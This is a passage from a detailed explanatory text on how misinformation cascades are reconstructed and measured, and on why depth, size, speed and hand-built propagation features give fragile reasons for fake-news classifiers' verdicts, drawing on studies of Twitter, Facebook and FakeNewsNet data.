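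They rebuilt each of the 28,062 cascades 100 times with each of nine combinations of γ and α, then compared the trees using the Jaccard index, which is the number of links two trees share divided by the number that appear in either. For cascades of more than about 100 accounts, the index was consistently below 0.2, and with γ at 0.25 it fell below 0.1. Two trees of the Eastmere cascade with an index of 0.2 would have the same source for about 133 of the 400 reposters.

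The probabilistic trees disagreed both with the time-inferred trees and with one another. Some disagreement among the probabilistic trees is inevitable because the method draws sources at random. It shows that follower counts and times usually leave many plausible sources for each repost. The disagreement with the time-inferred trees is harder to interpret because the probabilistic method leaves out the follower links, which are real evidence.

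Two trees that share few links could still have the same overall shape, so DeVerna and colleagues also compared depth, maximum breadth and structural virality across all the cascades. They compared every pair of the ten methods (nine probabilistic settings and time-inferred diffusion) on each measurement, and the distributions differed significantly in 122 of the 135 comparisons.

In samples this large, even trivial differences can be statistically significant, so the size of each difference is more informative than the number of significant results. The test measures the largest gap between two distributions. For depth, the gap between time-inferred diffusion and the probabilistic settings was 0.31 to 0.37, which means that at some depth, the share of cascades that go no deeper differs by 31 to 37 percentage points between the two methods. The gaps were 0.15 to 0.23 for maximum breadth and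 0.16 to 0.20 for structural virality. Between two probabilistic settings, the gap was never more than 0.15, and all 13 non-significant comparisons were of this kind.

Part of the gap in depth may arise because they plotted the average depth over 100 versions of each cascade, which can be a fraction such as 1.4, whereas a time-inferred tree always has a whole-number depth. But the probabilistic settings also differed from one another, and giving more weight to recency consistently produced deeper trees with higher structural virality and lower maximum breadth. A researcher can therefore lengthen the chains in a dataset by changing one parameter.

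The sentence "it passed through a long chain" may thus describe the reconstruction method more than the story. A classifier can still use reconstructed depth if the same method builds every tree, because the depth is calculated from real times and follower links, which may differ between true and false stories. But a reader will take the sentence as a fact about people passing on a story. A more accurate explanation would name the method or give the range of depths that several methods produce.

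Reasons that name particular accounts have a similar problem. In a separate test on 10,000 Twitter cascades from the week of the 2022 US midterm elections, DeVerna and colleagues ranked accounts by the number of reposts credited to them, first in the platform's stars and then in the reconstructed trees. The rank correlation was only 0.19 to 0.33 (1 means identical rankings). In one setting, the top 5 per cent of accounts in each ranking had a Jaccard overlap of only about 10 per cent. The stars credit too many reposts to the original posters and too few to the people in between, so an explanation that blames the spread on a few "key spreaders" could name different people depending on the method.

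### When people see posts from strangers

Time-inferred diffusion assumes that people repost only from accounts they follow. People could always find posts in other ways, such as search, but feed algorithms have made the assumption much weaker. DeVerna and colleagues cite figures showing that at least half of X's "For You" feed comes from accounts the user does not follow, and that friends' content takes up only 7 per cent of people's time on Instagram and 17 per cent on Facebook. X published its feed code in January 2026, and a walkthrough by codepointer, *How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, describes one component that fetches posts from followed accounts and another that searches the whole platform.

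In a 2023 experiment with US users of X, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*) found that 76 per cent had been using the algorithmic feed, the default, before the study began. That feed adds posts from accounts the user does not follow and changes the order of posts. The reordering also undermines the recency assumption, since the latest repost is not necessarily the one a person sees first. Follower links can also result from the feed. People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative accounts, so a link that a researcher collects later may have formed after the person first saw the account's posts in the feed.

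This objection is much stronger against a detector that reconstructs cascades on X today than against the data of Vosoughi and colleagues, whose cascades end in December 2016, the year Twitter introduced its feed algorithm.

Better data from the platforms would help, but some ambiguity would remain. DeVerna and colleagues describe two ways that researchers with access to Facebook's internal data have built trees. Suppose C clicks on B's reshare of A's post and then reshares the post from A's page. One group linked C to B, because C had seen the post through B, while another linked C to A, because C had pressed the button on A's post. Both groups had complete records of the clicks but disagreed about which event counts as getting the story from someone.

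Bluesky now publishes part of the path a post takes. In July 2025 it began to notify users when someone reposts their reposts (*More Control Over Your Notifications*, 2025). According to the website Connected Places, the underlying data now include a "via" field, which records when someone likes or reposts a post that reached them through another account's repost. Researchers could use this field to build trees with much less guesswork, but it would miss cases where someone saw a story in one place and reposted it from another, and it does not help with older cascades.

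### What can be measured without a tree

Some measurements are the same whichever method builds the tree. The size of the Eastmere cascade is always 401. The platform records the time of every repost, so the twelve seconds before the first one and the hour in which all 400 arrived don't change either. Measurements that combine time with structure vary with the method. The time a cascade took to reach a depth of ten depends on which accounts the method puts at that depth, and the average delay between a repost and its source depends on which source the method chooses.

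Size and timing still depend on what the researchers collected. Vosoughi and colleagues had access to Twitter's full archive and could keep posts that users deleted after the data were delivered, which most researchers cannot do. They also removed the 13.2 per cent of accounts that a program classified as bots. Someone who counts the Eastmere reposts a month later, or includes the bots, may get a different number than the explanation gives.

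Replies also avoid the problem, because each one is linked to the post it answers. DeVerna and colleagues note that reply trees are therefore much easier to reconstruct than repost trees. If a chain of replies under the Eastmere post is nine deep, anyone can open the thread and count them. The depth is harder to interpret, since the nine replies might come from two residents arguing about the land registry. Vosoughi and colleagues left replies out of their trees because they could not tell whether a reply agreed with the rumour or disputed it.

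These safer measurements cannot replace the missing shape of the cascade. Goel and colleagues plotted the growth over time of a sample of cascades with between 100 and 1,000 accounts. The cascade with the lowest structural virality, which was close to a pure broadcast, had almost the same growth curve as the one with the highest.

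## Whether false stories spread differently from true ones

An explanation such as "stories that spread like this one are more often false" assumes that false stories spread differently. The main evidence is a Twitter study by Vosoughi and colleagues that designers of detectors still cite. *Tracking evolving communities in fake news cascades using temporal graphs*, for instance, relies on it for the claim that false information spreads faster and more broadly than factual news. Later researchers have disputed how much of this difference remains after a fair comparison.

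### How the Twitter study chose its stories

Vosoughi and colleagues used fact-checks to find rumours on Twitter. They collected about 500,000 tweets that linked to one of six fact-checking sites, kept those that replied directly to another tweet, and treated the tweet being replied to as the rumour. A program then scored how closely the fact-check's headline matched that tweet. The researchers discarded pairs that scored below 0.5, read those between 0.5 and 0.9, and accepted the rest. They also searched Twitter's archive for other original tweets with the same link, image or text, and gathered all the reposts. This produced 82,605 false cascades, 24,409 true ones and 19,287 of mixed truth, involving about 3 million people.

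The Eastmere story would therefore enter the sample only if somebody had replied to a version of it with a link to a fact-check. Widely seen posts are more likely to get such a reply. The true stories in the sample are also unusual, because fact-checkers mostly examine claims that somebody doubts. A council notice about a road closure would never appear, so the study compares false claims with contested true ones.

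To test for this kind of bias, Vosoughi and colleagues had three students check a second sample of 13,240 cascades that none of the six sites had examined. The students agreed on 90 per cent of them, and the differences between true and false stories were almost the same as in the first sample. However, a rumour-detection program had selected these stories, so the second sample also lacks ordinary news.

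### Farther, faster and deeper

False cascades scored higher on all four measurements from the previous section. The average false cascade contained about 43 accounts and the average true one about 8. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1 per cent of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000. The deepest 0.01 per cent of false cascades, about eight of them, went more than 19 steps from the original post, while no true cascade went more than 12. True stories also took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. The differences were largest for political news.

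Influential accounts did not cause the difference in spread. People who spread false stories had fewer followers, followed fewer accounts, used Twitter less, had joined more recently and were less often verified than people who spread true ones. Pröllochs and Feuerriegel (2022) analysed the same data in *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media* and found a median of 410 followers for accounts in false cascades and 466 in true ones. The typical spreaders of false and true stories were therefore hard to tell apart.

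Vosoughi and colleagues then estimated the chance of a repost while holding these account traits fixed. The odds were 1.71 times as high for a false tweet as for a true or mixed one, which they describe as "70% more likely". An odds ratio is close to a ratio of probabilities only when reposts are rare. If a true tweet had a 50 per cent chance of a repost, the same odds ratio would give a false one a 63 per cent chance. Verified status had a larger effect than falsehood, with an odds ratio of 4.16.

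According to the supplement's tables, at least one person reposted 31,858 of the false cascades (38.6 per cent) and 6,149 of the true ones (25.2 per cent). This difference of 13.4 percentage points equals the largest gap between the true and false distributions that the supplement reports for size, depth and maximum breadth (0.134 in each case). On all three measurements, then, true and false cascades differ most in whether anybody reposted them.

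Topic mattered more than truth in whether people reposted a story. They reposted 63 per cent of the false political cascades and 37 per cent of the true ones. On other subjects, they reposted 26 per cent of the false cascades and 18 per cent of the true ones. True political cascades were therefore more likely to be reposted than false cascades on other subjects.

The number of cascades also overstates the evidence, because the cascades come from only 2,448 rumours, and those of the same rumour tend to be alike. The supplement gives standard errors that allow for this. The gap between true and false rumours is about 2.5 times its standard error for average depth (on a logarithmic scale) and about 2.4 times for size, both above the usual threshold of about 2. The gap in structural virality, which is defined only for cascades with at least one repost, is about 1.1 times its standard error, so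 chance could easily have produced it.

### Comparing cascades of the same size

A cascade's depth and breadth depend partly on its size. A cascade of two accounts can only have a depth of 1, while a cascade of 401 can have any depth up to 400. If false stories get more reposts, their cascades will also tend to be deeper and broader, even if people pass them on in the same way as true ones.

Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, removed this effect from the data of Vosoughi and colleagues. According to Orozco Camacho's slides on the paper, they matched each true cascade with a randomly drawn false cascade of the same size, left out every cascade without a match, and compared the depth, breadth, structural virality and speed of the two sets.

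Suppose, with invented numbers, that depth depends only on size, and that 1,000 true and 4,000 false cascades come in three sizes.

| Accounts in the cascade | Average depth, true or false | True cascades | False cascades | False cascades kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 800 | 2,400 | 800 |
| 10 | 2 | 180 | 1,200 | 180 |
| 100 | 4 | 20 | 400 | 20 |

After matching, true and false cascades have the same average depth, 1.24. Before matching, false cascades are deeper on average, at 1.60 compared with 1.24 for true ones.

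The real data resembled this example. Juul and Ugander report that the larger size of false cascades explains the structural differences "almost entirely". When they applied the same method to Goel and colleagues' data on videos, pictures, news and petitions, cascades of equal size still differed in shape between these kinds of content, so the method can detect such differences where they exist.

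*Tracking evolving communities in fake news cascades using temporal graphs* cites the paper for the finding that cascades of similar size can differ substantially in structure. That holds for petitions and pictures, but matching cascades by size removed most of the difference between true and false news.

Juul and Ugander conclude that false news is more "infectious", meaning that each person who shares it passes it to more people on average. The slides by Juul, in *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?*, explain why infectiousness need not affect shape. In a simple epidemic model with an unlimited population, each active sharer eventually either passes the story to somebody new or stops. If sharers pass it to *R*₀ people on average, the next event is a new share with probability *R*₀ / (1 + *R*₀) and a stop with probability 1 / (1 + *R*₀). A cascade of *s* accounts always needs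 *s* − 1 new shares and *s* stops, so any particular order of events has the probability

[*R*₀ / (1 + *R*₀)]^(*s* − 1) × [1 / (1 + *R*₀)]^*s*

The order does not appear in the formula, so every possible order is equally likely, whatever the value of *R*₀. The order, along with a random choice of which sharer acts, determines the tree. A higher *R*₀ makes large cascades more common, but it does not change how likely a cascade of 401 accounts is to be deep or shallow.

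If true and false stories spread by this process with different values of *R*₀, matching on size should remove all the differences in shape. It removes nearly all of them, which is consistent with a single mechanism, but the test is too limited to prove there is one. The largest true cascade had 1,649 accounts, so larger false cascades, the ones most people would call viral, could not be matched. About three quarters of the true cascades are a single post and have no shape to compare. The trees were also reconstructed by a rule that may hide real differences.

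According to Stanford News' *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread*, the researchers found that cascade patterns alone could not distinguish a true story from a false one if both had reached 100 people. Ugander adds that warning users about stories with long chains would slow true and false news equally. For the same reason, "this story is suspect because it passed through a long chain" is a weaker explanation than it seems. For the Eastmere post, the depth adds almost nothing once we know the size, 401. A later section considers whether a neural network can find subtler patterns in the trees.

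### Counting the reposts each post attracts

Pröllochs and Feuerriegel modelled how many direct reposts each of about 3.7 million posts and reposts received. The model controls for the sharer's followers, activity and verified status. It also gives each cascade its own baseline, called a random effect, so that one unusually popular cascade does not distort the result.

The model still predicts about 22 per cent more reposts for a false rumour than for a true one when both are of average age and depth. A simpler version, which assumes that age and depth affect true and false rumours equally, predicts about 7 per cent more. Both results fit Juul and Ugander's account, since they use "infectiousness" to mean the number of reposts that each share attracts.

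In the paper's raw averages, each account in a false cascade attracted 0.977 reposts and each account in a true cascade 0.879. This difference only reflects the larger size of false cascades. In any tree of *n* accounts, everyone except the original poster reposted from exactly one other account, so the average is always (*n* − 1)/*n*.

The analysis does conflict with Juul and Ugander on depth. Reposts become rarer further from the original post, but less sharply for false rumours. In the model, moving one standard deviation deeper (roughly one and a half steps) cuts expected reposts by about 27 per cent for a true rumour and 12 per cent for a false one. Pröllochs and Feuerriegel interpret this as herd behaviour, in which people far down the chain conform to earlier sharers instead of filtering out falsehoods. If the analysis is right, false cascades should be somewhat deeper than true cascades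 of the same size.

The two results may be compatible if the effect appears mainly in large false cascades, because matching discards those. The effect is hard to see in ordinary cascades, since the median account in both true and false cascades was one step from the original post.

The wording around a story may explain part of how it spreads. Pröllochs, Bär and Feuerriegel (2021), in *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors*, counted positive and negative words in the same Twitter data. For false rumours, wording that was one standard deviation more positive went with cascades about 61 per cent larger and 38 per cent longer-lived, but with only 5 per cent more structural virality. For true rumours, negative wording went with wider spread. The paper makes no causal claims. It also describes the words in one place as coming from replies to the rumours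 and elsewhere as the language of the rumours themselves, so it is unclear whether the association is with the writer's wording or the audience's.

### Fast by one clock and slow by another

The claim that false stories spread faster depends on how speed is measured. Vosoughi and colleagues measured how long cascades took to reach a given size or depth, which excludes every cascade that never reached it. The largest true cascade had 1,649 accounts, so the sixfold difference in the time to reach 1,500 people depends on the few true cascades that had between 1,500 and 1,649 accounts.

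Pröllochs and Feuerriegel measured the delay between a repost and the post it came from. The median delay was about four and a half hours in false cascades and 46 minutes in true ones. The median repost came about 12 hours after the original post in false cascades and an hour and a half after it in true ones. False cascades collected more late reposts because they lasted longer, an average of 150 hours against 72 for true ones according to Pröllochs and colleagues.

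*Network Inference from a Mixture of Diffusion Models for Fake News Mitigation* (2020) reports a similar pattern in smaller Twitter datasets. The average time between posts was longer in fake cascades, and the difference was statistically significant.

These results are compatible, because a story can reach a large audience quickly and then keep circulating for weeks. But they undermine "it spread quickly" as a reason for a verdict. The Eastmere post gained 400 reposts in an hour, which looks false if speed is measured by the time taken to reach a given size, but true if it is measured by the delay between posts. A classifier can use either measure, because it learns in training which direction is suspicious. A reader told only that the story spread "quickly" can't tell which measure the classifier used.

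### Other platforms and smaller samples

Evidence from outside the main Twitter dataset is mixed. In a note, Vosoughi and colleagues describe an earlier study by Friggeri and colleagues of about 4,000 Facebook rumours, in which true and false rumours differed little in depth and true rumours had more shares each. They reply that the sample was small, that it predates the rise of false news after 2013, and that more shares do not necessarily mean deeper, broader or faster spread.

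Mendoza, Valenzuela and colleagues (2023), in *A Study on Information Disorders on Social Networks*, studied 1,000 stories that Chilean fact-checkers had examined between 2019 and 2021, and could trace about a third of them to Twitter. They concluded that false information reached more users on Twitter and Facebook, but that Instagram seemed less affected. Their Twitter trees consist of replies, so the researchers did not have to guess who reposted from whom. The largest gap between the true and false distributions was 0.206 for size (p ≈ 0.01) and 0.168 for depth (p ≈ 0.08). The depth gap is larger than the 0.134 in Vosoughi and colleagues' data, but it is not significant at the usual threshold because the sample is much smaller.

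Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Conspiracy vs science*, compared discussions of conspiracy theories and science on a social media platform, using 1.4 million posts and 18 million comments. Conspiracy discussions were larger and deeper, which Kauk, Kreysa and Schweinberger (2025), in *Large-scale analysis of fact-checked stories on Twitter reveals graded effects of ambiguity*, treat as support for the Twitter findings. But the study compared topics rather than true and false stories, and Vosoughi and colleagues point out that conspiracy stories can be true and science stories false.

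Kauk and colleagues also ran a new test on about 2 million tweets covering 123 stories that Snopes or PolitiFact had rated. They counted how often each story returned as a new peak of activity, from once to 31 times. Falsehood alone did not significantly predict the number of peaks, but ambiguity, meaning a rating between "false" and "true", did. A model with both factors fitted best, and ambiguity had the stronger effect, but the model explained only a small part of the variation. Stories that keep coming back may therefore be half-true more often than false, which is a problem for a classifier with two labels. The sample has only 22 true stories and 9 mixed ones, so the size of either effect is uncertain.

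The largest comparison contradicts the Twitter study on speed. In *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, González-Bailón and colleagues (2024) analysed the resharing trees of about a billion posts from around the time of the 2020 US election and found that misinformation spread more slowly than other posts. It travelled from person to person through long chains that a small number of very active users kept going, while other material spread mainly as broadcasts from Facebook Pages. The researchers think Facebook's moderation was a likely cause, because its rules mostly targeted Pages and Groups, not sharing between individuals.

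Long chains did mark misinformation in that setting, but the rules of one platform in one period probably helped create the pattern. If Facebook moderated individuals more strictly and Pages less, the pattern might disappear or reverse. Platform rules can also change the difference in size, which survives Juul and Ugander's test. X now attaches corrections written by users to some posts, and *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* finds that these notes lead to sizable reductions in engagement. A false post with a note may therefore spread less than a true post without one.

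### From a group difference to one story

Even a real and stable difference between false and true stories as groups may reveal little about a single story. As an invented example, suppose researchers measure the depth of 10,000 false and 10,000 true cascades, all with at least one repost, and get these results.

| Depth | False cascades | True cascades | Chance that a cascade of this depth is false |
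|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,000 | 7,600 | 48% |
| 2 | 1,700 | 1,500 | 53% |
| 3 | 800 | 600 | 57% |
| 4 | 500 | 300 | 63% |

The average depth is 1.48 for false cascades and 1.36 for true ones. The difference of 0.12 is about eleven times its standard error, so it is almost certainly not due to chance. A paper could correctly report that false stories spread significantly deeper.

Suppose the Eastmere cascade has a depth of 3. Half the cascades in the sample are false, so before anyone measured the depth, the chance that the story was false was 50 per cent. Given a depth of 3, the chance is 57 per cent, because 800 of the 1,400 cascades with that depth are false. The best rule based on depth alone classifies a story as false if its depth is 2 or more. It correctly classifies 3,000 false cascades and 7,600 true ones, so it is right 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin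 toss.

The result also depends on how common false stories are. If only one story in ten were false, a depth of 3 would raise the chance that a story is false from 10 to about 13 per cent. If a moderator removed every story of that depth, about seven in eight of those removed would be true.

The real Twitter data give a similar result. If a sample contains equal numbers of true and false stories, the accuracy of the best single cut-off is 50 per cent plus half the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. With a gap of 0.134, this is 56.7 per cent, and the best rule is to call a story false if anybody reposted it. In the actual sample, false cascades outnumber true ones by more than three to one, so always answering "false" would be right 77 per cent of the time.

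Depth is more informative at the extremes. Every cascade in the sample with a depth over 12 was false or mixed, so a depth of 20 would be a strong reason to suspect a story of the same kind, but very few stories spread that deeply.

The best argument for using propagation features is that a classifier can combine many weak signs. In the invented data, a depth of 3 multiplies the odds of falsehood by 1.33. Five independent signs of that strength would multiply them by about 4.2, raising a 50 per cent chance to 81 per cent. But size, depth and maximum breadth are far from independent, because for all three the main difference between true and false stories is whether a post got any reposts. An explanation that lists them as three reasons would count much of the same evidence three times.

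## Hand-built propagation features as reasons

A classifier that combines many weak features of how a story spreads can still give reasons, as long as people can name every feature. In *Information Credibility on Twitter* (2011), Castillo, Mendoza and Poblete measured the characteristics and credibility of users. In *Prominent Features of Rumor Propagation in Online Social Media* (2013), Kwon, Cha and colleagues took features from the network through which a rumour spreads. In their work on hierarchical propagation networks, Shu and colleagues calculated 32 features for each story and tested how well they separate fake stories from real ones.

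### Two networks and 32 measurements

Shu and colleagues build two networks for each story. The repost network has the article at its root, followed by every post that shares it and then all the reposts, so it joins all of the story's cascades. The reply network contains the conversations under those posts.

The researchers used follower lists to reconstruct who reposted from whom. When a reposter followed several accounts that had already shared the story, they treated the first to share it as the source, so the depth of the repost network depends on this rule.

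Fourteen of the features are structural, thirteen are temporal and five are linguistic. These examples cover all three kinds:

- the share of a story's original posts that anybody reposted
- the number of levels in the repost network
- the time from the first post to the last repost, which serves as the story's lifespan
- the time from the first post to the last reply
- the average sentiment of the replies, which a program called VADER scores using a list of positive and negative words

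The linguistic features use only replies, because a repost repeats the original text.

### How well the features classify

The stories come from FakeNewsNet, a collection that Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues (2018) built from two fact-checking websites, PolitiFact for political stories and GossipCop for celebrity ones. Many stories had no recorded spread on Twitter. Among the political stories, 351 of the 432 fake ones had a propagation network, but only 277 of the 624 real ones did. Among the celebrity stories, 3,684 of the 5,323 fake ones and 6,945 of the 16,817 real ones had one.

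Shu and colleagues trained on a random 80 per cent of the stories, tested on the rest, and averaged the results over five repeats. They tried four standard classifiers with default settings (naive Bayes, a decision tree, logistic regression and a random forest) and reported the best one for each set of features. One comparison used LIWC, a program that counts words in psychological categories.

| Features | Accuracy, PolitiFact | Accuracy, GossipCop |
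|---|---|---|
| Structural only | 0.681 | 0.826 |
| Temporal only | 0.793 | 0.826 |
| Linguistic only | 0.659 | 0.578 |
| Repost network only | 0.807 | 0.852 |
| Reply network only | 0.834 | 0.843 |
| All 32 | 0.843 | 0.861 |
| LIWC text features | 0.830 | 0.725 |
| LIWC and all 32 | 0.872 | 0.869 |

On celebrity stories, the propagation features beat the LIWC features by almost 14 points. On political stories they led by 1.3 points, a difference of fewer than two stories in a test set of about 125. Bhattarai and colleagues' LIWC score on PolitiFact was six points lower than the one in this comparison, so the choice of stories and classifier matters more than the 1.3-point lead. The propagation features are competitive with BERT, which scored 88 and 85 per cent in the same comparison, but they do not clearly beat a good text classifier.

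Adding LIWC features to the propagation features raised accuracy on political stories by about three percentage points, so the two probably provide different information. Shu and colleagues write that temporal features did better than structural ones on both collections, but the two tied on GossipCop. On PolitiFact, a classifier using only temporal features caught 96 per cent of the fake stories, but 28 per cent of the stories it flagged were real.

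The published precision, recall and accuracy are consistent only if about half the test stories were fake, so guessing would score about 50 per cent. On GossipCop, the classifier using the full set of features flagged 87 per cent of the fake stories, and the published scores imply that it also flagged about 15 per cent of the real ones. If only one celebrity story in ten were fake, it would flag 87 fake stories and about 135 real ones in every thousand.

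### A reason for one story

Shu and colleagues got their best results from a random forest, but they found little difference between the four classifiers. Logistic regression, which is much easier to read, is therefore a reasonable model for showing what a reason could look like. It gives each feature a coefficient and adds up the results:

log-odds of "fake" = *b*₀ + Σᵢ *b*ᵢ × (*x*ᵢ − average of *x*ᵢ)

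Here *x*ᵢ is the story's value for feature *i*, and *b*₀ is the log-odds for a story that is average on every feature. If half the training stories are fake, we can set *b*₀ to 0, which means a 50 per cent chance that such a story is fake.

Suppose 25 people posted the Eastmere article independently, and one of their posts is the one with 400 reposts and 60 replies. Five of the other 24 posts got 25 reposts between them, and none of the 24 got a reply. Each average below is the midpoint between the averages Shu and colleagues published for fake and real PolitiFact stories. The coefficients and the Eastmere values are invented.

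| Feature | Eastmere | Average | Coefficient (invented) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of original posts that anyone reposted | 0.24 | 0.12 | 5 | +0.60 |
| Average sentiment of replies | −0.10 | 0.026 | −3 | +0.38 |
| Levels in the repost network | 7 | 5.71 | 0.2 | +0.26 |
| Posts and reposts | 450 | 990 | −0.0004 | +0.22 |
| Share of original posts with a reply | 0.04 | 0.075 | 4 | −0.14 |

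The contributions add up to 1.31, which corresponds to a 79 per cent probability that the story is fake. The program could then print: "The score is high mainly because people reposted 6 of the 25 posts sharing this article, twice the average share." This explanation is faithful because the contributions are the whole calculation. The program could also calculate exactly how a different feature value would have changed the score. With an average share of reposted posts, the probability would have been 67 per cent.

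A high share of reposted posts suggests a fake story because, in the published averages, users reposted 16 per cent of the original posts in a fake political story and 8 per cent in a real one.

That comparison depends on how the share is averaged. Shu and colleagues calculated it for each story and then averaged across stories, so a story with two posts counts as much as one with 9,000. If we pool the posts, the order reverses and real stories have the higher share. The average fake political story had about 416 original posts, of which people reposted 57, or 14 per cent. The average real one had about 537, of which people reposted 85, or 16 per cent. The counts in the 2018 FakeNewsNet paper show the same reversal, with 14 per cent for fake stories and 17 per cent for real ones.

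Both calculations are correct. If one real story has 10 posts and no reposts, and another has 990 posts, of which people repost 160, the average share of posts reposted per story is 8 per cent, but the share of all posts is 16 per cent. The classifier receives one share per story, so the per-story average describes what it uses. A reader could easily take that average to mean that people repost political posts twice as often when the story is fake, which is wrong for these data. The same problem arises with replies. The average share of posts with a reply is higher for fake political stories (9 per cent against 6), but the share of all posts is lower (6 per cent against 8).

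The averages also don't show how unusual Eastmere's 24 per cent is. The share ranges from 0 to 1 among both fake and real stories, partly because a story with a single post can only score 0 or 1. An explanation would need the full distribution to turn 24 per cent into a probability.

### Features that change direction

The size coefficient in the Eastmere table is negative because fake political stories had smaller networks on average than real ones. For celebrity stories, the coefficient would have to be positive.

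| Average per story | PolitiFact, fake | PolitiFact, real | GossipCop, fake | GossipCop, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts and reposts | 775 | 1,205 | 272 | 109 |
| Share of bots among accounts | 23% | 21% | 29% | 32% |
| Levels in the repost network | 5.93 | 5.49 | 3.89 | 3.43 |
| Share of original posts that anyone reposted | 16% | 8% | 15% | 5% |
| Average sentiment of replies | 0.007 | 0.045 | 0.051 | 0.077 |

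Shu and colleagues list network size among the features that differ consistently between fake and real news, although, as the first section noted, the difference runs in opposite directions in different collections. This does not reduce accuracy, because each classifier learns the right direction for its own collection. But it misleads a reader who learns from one explanation that small networks are suspicious and applies that elsewhere.

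In FakeNewsNet, the share of bots among the accounts spreading a story does little to support a fake verdict, although many people associate bots with fake news. In the 2018 description of the dataset, Shu and colleagues ran a bot-detection program on 10,000 users and classified about 22 per cent of those involved with fake political news as bots, compared with 9 per cent for real news. When they later averaged the share of bots per story, the gap almost disappeared for political stories and was not significant, while real celebrity stories had a significantly higher share of bots than fake ones. Telling a reader that a third of the accounts sharing a celebrity story were bots would therefore be weak evidence that the story is real.

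In both collections, the last three features in the table show that fake stories have deeper repost networks, a higher share of reposted posts and more negative replies. Size is a less likely explanation for the depth result here than in the main Twitter dataset, because fake political stories have deeper networks even though their average size is smaller. But a few enormous networks may dominate that average, since the largest has 35,189 posts, and a proper test would match stories by size. The differences are also small for depth (about half a level) and sentiment (less than 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1).

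Fake stories had shorter lifespans than real ones in both FakeNewsNet collections, but in the data of Vosoughi and colleagues, false cascades lasted about twice as long as true ones. FakeNewsNet's lifespan runs from the first post about a story to the last repost in any cascade, while the other measure covers a single cascade. An explanation could describe a short lifespan on either measure as "it died out quickly", which would suggest a fake story on the first measure and a true one on the second.

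### What an importance score leaves out

Shu and colleagues used Gini importance, a standard score for random forests, to find out which features mattered most. The score is based on impurity, which measures how mixed the fake and real stories in a group are. If a fraction *p* of the group is fake, the impurity is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.5 for an even mix and 0 for a group with only one label.

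Suppose 100 stories, half of them fake, reach a point in a tree that tests whether the last reply came within a month of the first post. Sixty stories pass, 45 of them fake, and 40 fail, 5 of them fake. The impurity is 0.375 in the first group and 0.219 in the second. The average, weighted by group size, is 0.313, so the test reduces the impurity by about 0.19 from its starting value of 0.5. A feature's importance is the sum of these reductions wherever the trees use it, weighted by how many training stories reach each point and averaged over the forest.

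On PolitiFact, the most important feature was the time from the first post to the last reply, followed by the time from the first post to the last repost. On GossipCop, it was the share of original posts that anybody reposted, followed by the number of original posts.

These explanations are global, so explaining a single verdict of the random forest would require a local method such as SHAP. The ranking is also unsigned, so it does not show whether a long delay suggests a fake story or a real one.

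The ranking is open to question because Gini importance tends to favour features with many distinct values, which give a tree more places to divide the stories. A lifespan in seconds has nearly as many values as there are stories, while depth on PolitiFact has about a dozen. Gini importance is also split between features that measure nearly the same thing, such as the times of the last reply and the last repost. Accuracy by feature group is better evidence that timing matters on PolitiFact, where temporal features alone were 11 points more accurate than structural ones.

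### What a long lifespan measures

Lifespan may be the best reason available for political stories, but in the PolitiFact data it depends mostly on when different people happened to post about a story, sometimes years apart, and little on how long any one post kept circulating. The plots in Shu and colleagues' 2019 version of the paper show story lifespans on a scale that runs to about 350 million, which is eleven years if the unit is seconds, as the other plots suggest. The scale for the lifespan of each story's deepest cascade ends at about 800,000 seconds, or nine days.

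The way Shu and colleagues collected those posts could produce such gaps. According to the 2018 paper, they searched Twitter for each story's headline and periodically added new posts and reactions, so older stories had more time to collect late posts. The fake political stories came from PolitiFact's "fake news" page and the real ones from its list of claims ruled "true", and the procedure doesn't ensure that the two lists cover the same years. If the real stories are older on average, a classifier could use lifespan as a rough measure of age. This is difficult to check, because only 167 of the 624 real political stories have a recorded publication date, compared with 296 of the 432 fake ones.

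Headline searches can also pick up unrelated posts. In his master's thesis, *Content-agnostic cascade-wise ranking of Fake News on Online Social Media*, Toussaint (2022) checked 29 FakeNewsNet posts by hand and found that 7, all labelled "fake", did not match their story. The sample is very small, and its posts' identification numbers date them all to between late 2009 and early 2011, so it may overstate the error rate in the whole collection. But an unrelated old post would add years to a story's measured lifespan.

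About 90 per cent of the celebrity stories on GossipCop scored below 5 out of 10, so the site supplied few real ones. Shu and colleagues labelled its low-scoring stories fake and took the real stories from a single outlet, E! Online, treating everything it published as true. Any habit of the people who share E! Online articles can therefore look like a sign of truth.

FakeNewsNet's counts suggest such a habit. About 80,000 accounts produced 877,000 posts about the real celebrity stories, an average of 11 each. For the fake stories, about 265,000 accounts produced 520,000 posts, an average of 2 each. People reposted only 3 per cent of the posts about real stories. Some accounts probably post E! Online headlines routinely, perhaps automatically, and few people respond. This would also explain why the real celebrity stories have the larger share of bots. If so, the most important feature on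 GossipCop, the share of posts that anybody reposted, may mainly identify the publisher, as "(Reuters)" did in the ISOT corpus.

*Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues, 2021) found signs of the same selection in FakeNewsNet's text. The title words most strongly associated with the unreliable class were mostly celebrity names, such as "brad", "pitt" and "jenner". A simple word-based model that used only titles was right about 78 per cent of the time, and a much larger model that also used the articles was right only 81 per cent of the time.

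A test on similar collections shows that stories' lifespans can reflect how researchers collected them, though none of this proves that FakeNewsNet's do. In *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks*, Wu and Hooi (2022) trained a random forest on only the number of reposts and comments a post received and the time they spanned. Each post had one of four labels, so guessing would score about 25 per cent. They also kept all posts about the same event together, in either the training data or the test data.

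| Collection | Number of interactions | Time span | Both | Best existing detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 43.0% | 37.1% | 44.2% | 42.8% |
| Twitter16 | 43.3% | 44.9% | 55.6% | 44.3% |
| PHEME | 23.2% | 27.3% | 26.9% | 43.4% |

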